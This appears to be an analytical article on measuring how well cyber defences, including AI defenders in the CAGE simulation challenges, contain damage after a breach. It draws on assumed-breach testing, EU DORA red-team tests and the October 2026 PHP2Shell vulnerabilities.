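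Didier Sornette, who worked on both of the breach studies with Maillart, uses the term "dragon kings" for events so large that they do not fit the distribution of the others, because a different mechanism produces them. Wheatley and colleagues write that researchers have reported dragon kings in several fields, including financial crashes and nuclear accidents. Sornette argues that the mechanism can leave signs as it builds up, so a dragon king may be partly predictable, unlike a black swan. A forecast from extreme value theory extends the curve of ordinary losses, so it will be too low for a dragon king.

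A build-up gives useful warning only if it is visible and its signs do not appear too often without a disaster. Some cyber disasters may meet the first condition. An outsider can see that thousands of organisations rely on one product, or that many have not fixed a serious flaw. NotPetya had an even clearer precursor in the WannaCry malware, which had spread worldwide through the same Windows flaw six weeks earlier. But WannaCry gave warning of only one of the ways NotPetya spread. NotPetya also used stolen passwords, so companies that had installed the fix could still lose their machines.

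## Can tests measure how well damage is contained?

Testers can measure how much damage an attack does after a defender misses it, even though no benchmark can show how often a defender will miss attacks that nobody has foreseen. They don't need to invent a new attack to do this, because they can give the attacker control of one machine at the start. Testers already use simulated networks to score AI defenders by damage and disruption, though the scores have serious faults. EU regulators also require some financial firms to let testers attack their working systems. Limiting how far an intruder can get helps against many kinds of attack, but it helps much less when the intruder comes in through a shared supplier or through a security product, as one attacker did in October 2026.

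### Ten misses that cost more than thirty

Suppose two defenders each face 100 attacks. The first misses fewer than the second, but the attacks it misses spread much further.

| | Detection rate | Attacks missed | Machines reached per miss | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Defender B | 70% | 30 | 50 | 1,500 |

A detects a larger share of attacks than B but loses more than six times as many machines. To lose as few machines as B without limiting the spread, A would have to catch 98.5% of attacks.

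The total number of machines lost is a better measure than the average number lost per missed attack. If a defender starts catching small attacks that it used to miss, the average will rise even though it loses fewer machines overall. The total should also include machines that an attacker reached before the defender caught the attack.

Counting machines is crude, since one payroll server may matter more than 500 laptops. A fuller test would report several measures:

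| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Machines reached | Machines on which the attacker could run commands |
| Time to containment | Time from the first break-in until the attacker stops reaching anything new |
| Time to recovery | Time from the first disruption until services are back and the attacker is out |
| Services kept running | Share of users' ordinary requests that succeed during the test |
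| Loss with the AI defender off | All of the above when the AI does nothing |
| Loss with the AI defender wrong | All of the above when the AI acts on a mistake, such as isolating healthy servers |

The last two measures matter because intruders often disable security software, and because a faulty defender can itself do great harm, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. They also show how much the AI contributes. If B lost 1,500 machines with its AI running and 1,800 with it off, the network's design would account for most of the containment.

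In an assumed-breach test, the attacker starts with a working login or control of a machine. The tester doesn't need to know which flaw let the attacker in, so the result applies to entry through flaws that nobody has found yet. However, the test covers only the subsequent steps that the testers think of, and a real attacker may take new ones.

### What the CAGE challenges charge for

The CAGE challenges are public contests in which AI agents defend a simulated network. The TTCP CAGE working group (2024), part of a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, released the fourth challenge in February 2024.

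In the second CAGE challenge, the defender can, for example, remove a malicious program, set up a decoy or restore a machine to a clean state. The defender loses points each turn according to how much access the attacker has to each machine, and loses more whenever it restores one (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, *Beyond CAGE*, 2022). A perfect score is zero.

The fourth challenge puts more weight on disruption, because defenders also lose points when simulated employees can't work. According to the official rules, *cage challenge 4*, defenders lose these points even if they caused the problem by restoring an employee's machine, and penalties are higher in areas critical to the current mission.

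But a defender with a good average score can still fail badly in some games. In the first challenge, the defender lost ten points for every turn in which the attacker controlled the most important server. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winner lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 turns against one attacker, and concludes that on average the attacker never took this server. The average would also be 8.09 if the winner lost five points in each of 99 games and 314 in the hundredth, where the attacker could have held the server for about 30 turns. Results from a containment test should include the worst games as well as the average.

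The scores have also measured the wrong things. *CybORG++* (2024) found that in the second challenge, the defender reliably lost points only for certain types of break-in. Rice and colleagues discovered that the simulator in the fourth challenge deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the published reward tables. This penalty accounts for 41% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two standard defenders, and for about 40 of the 51 points by which KEEP trails the other, H-MARL. H-MARL's lead is therefore weak evidence that it limits damage better than KEEP.

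It is reasonable for the simulator to deduct points for restoration, because restoration interrupts people's work. But the simulator also deducts points for orders that it ignores because the agent is still busy with an earlier one. H-MARL normally checks whether an agent is busy before sending an order. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, H-MARL lost another 146 points per game, even though the actions carried out on the network were exactly the same.

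Small differences in score mean little. The average of 100 games for KEEP has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the top two entries on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) warn in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that training with scoring systems that combine many penalties and incentives can push agents towards worse and possibly riskier ways of defending a network.

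### A weaker attacker that did more damage

Rice and colleagues' altered attacker was more destructive by design, so their test couldn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. Wolk and colleagues ran a cleaner test in the second challenge. The usual attacker, Meander, never returns to a machine it has broken into, even if the defender has since forced it out. The altered version, RandomMeander, can go back, but it also wastes turns attacking machines it still controls.

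The table shows the average number of points lost in games of 100 turns. The last three defenders had not trained against RandomMeander.

| Defender | Against Meander | Against RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 972 | 794 |
| Acts at random | 566 | 428 |
| Only restores machines, by a fixed rule | 193 | 175 |
| Multi-Ensemble (many trained models that vote) | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Tuned PPO (a single trained model) | 22.8 | 37.5 |
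| HPPO (one model picks the action, another the target) | 57.9 | 42.1 |

RandomMeander did less damage than Meander when nobody resisted, so it was the weaker attacker. It still did more damage than Meander against five of the six trained defenders that Wolk and colleagues tested, probably because those defenders had never learned to deal with an intruder that comes back.

Compared with the undefended network in the first row, Multi-Ensemble prevented 98.0% of the damage from Meander and 96.6% of the damage from RandomMeander. Its losses rose by more than a third, but it still did far better than no defender or the fixed rule.

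Changes to the network did more harm. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two servers, Multi-Ensemble's total loss over all game types tripled, from 57 to 172 points. One likely reason is that its decoys suited only the old operating systems. The loss rose by only about a quarter when the researchers gave the attacker extra routes through the network, a change they consider more realistic. The fixed rule usually lost far more, 824 points, but its result changed by only a few per cent on the altered networks. A company could keep a fixed rule as a fallback for its AI defender.

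### Attacking banks with permission

Financial firms in the EU face more realistic tests. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing banks and other firms with attacks modelled on real threats. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied since January 2025. It requires such tests, normally at least every three years, from the firms that regulators select. A test goes roughly as follows:

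1. Specialists in threat intelligence study the firm and describe who might attack it and how.
2. A red team follows these scenarios on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test.
3. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders go through what happened together, and the firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a password or access to a machine. The test can then continue past a barrier that held, which shows what would happen if a different attacker got through. The rest of the exercise is then, in effect, an assumed-breach test.

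Most of the scenarios come from known threats. DORA's detailed rules require at least three scenarios, but one may be forward-looking and even fictional, so a test can include an attack that nobody has carried out yet.

These tests can show which important systems an intruder could reach and how long the defenders would take to notice. They can't show much about recovery, because the red team must not encrypt a bank's real records to see how fast it restores them. A bank also can't safely switch off its defences for a few weeks to find out what its AI contributes. Both measurements need a copy of the network. The results are confidential and have no common score, so a buyer can't use them to compare products.

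### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent emergency shows how hard it is to judge containment outside a test. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, reports that people working on PHP suspected a flaw in 2024 but couldn't see how anyone would exploit it. Researchers using OpenAI's models later found a way. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Details reportedly leaked before the planned fix.

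PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. In the ten hours before the announcement, Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws, and by the next day it had seen millions. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any attempt succeed.

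SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers 35 times. Researchers use such servers to attract and record attacks, and the researcher Adel Karimi had deliberately made these ones easy to attack. Another group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

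Some early reports were wrong or incomplete. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026). On 25 October an attacker took full control of 25 firewalls, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government, but this became public only three days later, when The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported it.

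### Why was there so little known damage?

The record shows that fixes came out, some sites went offline and few confirmed break-ins followed, but it doesn't show whether the first two caused the third.

*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the flaws potentially affected more than 22.6 million systems on the internet, yet no WordPress site had been compromised by 30 October. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. The flaws may have been hard to exploit, though skilled teams could evidently do it. One security startup's team built a working exploit in less than a day, and the head of another company, Trail of Bits, said that its unreleased exploit worked on ordinary server set-ups. Perhaps most attackers lacked the skill or the time in the first week. Some may also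 have succeeded without anyone noticing.

Researchers could have tested some of this by putting decoys online, say 200 ordinary-looking websites, half with the fix and half without. If attackers had broken into 40 of the unpatched sites and none of the patched ones, fast patching would probably have prevented a lot of damage. If attackers had broken into neither group, patching could not explain why there was so little damage. Karimi's decoys can't settle this because they were unusually easy targets.

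Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. We can't tell from the low damage, because site owners had to decide before they knew how hard the flaws were to exploit. Suppose a break-in would harm a site as much as 30 days (720 hours) offline. Closing for four hours to install the fix would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 4/720, or about 0.6%, chance of preventing a break-in. On 21 October a bank could reasonably fear a risk that high, though perhaps a site with nothing worth stealing could not.

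### When the firewall is the way in

Containment seems to depend less on the kind of attack than detection does. A barrier between two parts of a network can stop an intruder even if the exploit they used is never identified. If a company divides 1,000 machines into 20 zones of 50 and the barriers hold, an intruder who breaks into one machine can reach at most 50, whichever flaw let them in.

The firewall attack partly supports this. The attacker began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, narrowed it to 240 targets and took over 25. A company that had kept its management page off the internet would have blocked this route without knowing about the flaws or needing a new defence for each new one. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another PHP flaw that could open the same route.

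Limiting PHP's permissions was a sensible second barrier. Code that gets in through PHP normally has only those permissions, so the attacker needed another flaw, Fragnesia, to take full control of the firewalls. Fragnesia had been public since May. Palo Alto Networks, which made the firewalls, released a fix for it only in late November (Arghire, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*).

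The attack also shows where the argument fails. Companies use firewalls to separate the zones of their networks, and an intruder who controls a firewall may be able to remove that separation. This attacker moved from the firewalls to Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on Windows networks, and extracted passwords or other login data. Many companies had the same weakness at the same time. *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (Zorz, 2026) reported that on 22 October every version of Palo Alto Networks' firewall software was affected and none had a fix. Four days later, only some versions had one, according to *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (Security NEXT, 2026).

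A shared supplier causes a similar problem, because companies let its updates through every barrier. The NotPetya malware got into companies this way. Separation also can't help if the first machine the intruder reaches already holds what they want.

These exceptions could reverse the comparison between defenders A and B. If nine of B's 30 misses came through a shared supplier or a security product and reached 1,000 machines each, B would lose 10,050 machines, slightly more than A.

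Testers can look for this weakness in an assumed-breach test by starting the attacker in different places: an ordinary laptop, a public web server, a supplier's update system, the firewall and the AI defender's own administrator account. The last is important because anyone who captured an AI that can isolate machines and lock accounts would gain the same powers. Testers should report the machines reached from each starting point separately, because an average would hide the worst result.

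### What reports of real incidents add

Testers still have to choose the starting points and decide how much each kind of damage matters. Reports of real incidents can help with both. Under DORA, financial firms must report major incidents to their regulator, with details such as the number of clients affected, how long services were down and what the incident cost. Testers could use these figures to check whether recovery times in a simulated network are realistic.

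Reports of major incidents alone can't show how often containment works. Suppose intruders break into 200 companies, and 180 of them stop the intruders at the first machine. If only the other 20 report, it will look as though every break-in spreads, when only one in ten did. Regulators therefore also need reports of the 180 near misses. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. It leaves reporting them voluntary, so the reports will probably come mostly from companies with good security teams.

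Near misses can also give early warning. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug since 2024. If more specialists had heard about it then, one of them might have seen the danger before AI models could turn it into an attack. But telling more people also makes a leak more likely, and this flaw reportedly leaked anyway.

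Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of close calls from pilots and others, and it removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate the airlines, so people have less to fear from reporting to it. A similar body for cyber security could publish how far intruders got and what stopped them, but leave out details of flaws that still have no fix.

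Incident reports could also show whether the tests predict how much damage real incidents do. Financial regulators in the EU receive both the reports and the results of the DORA tests, so they could check whether firms whose red teams reached few important systems later have smaller incidents. Major incidents are rare at any one firm, so the regulators would probably have to pool several years of data from many countries.
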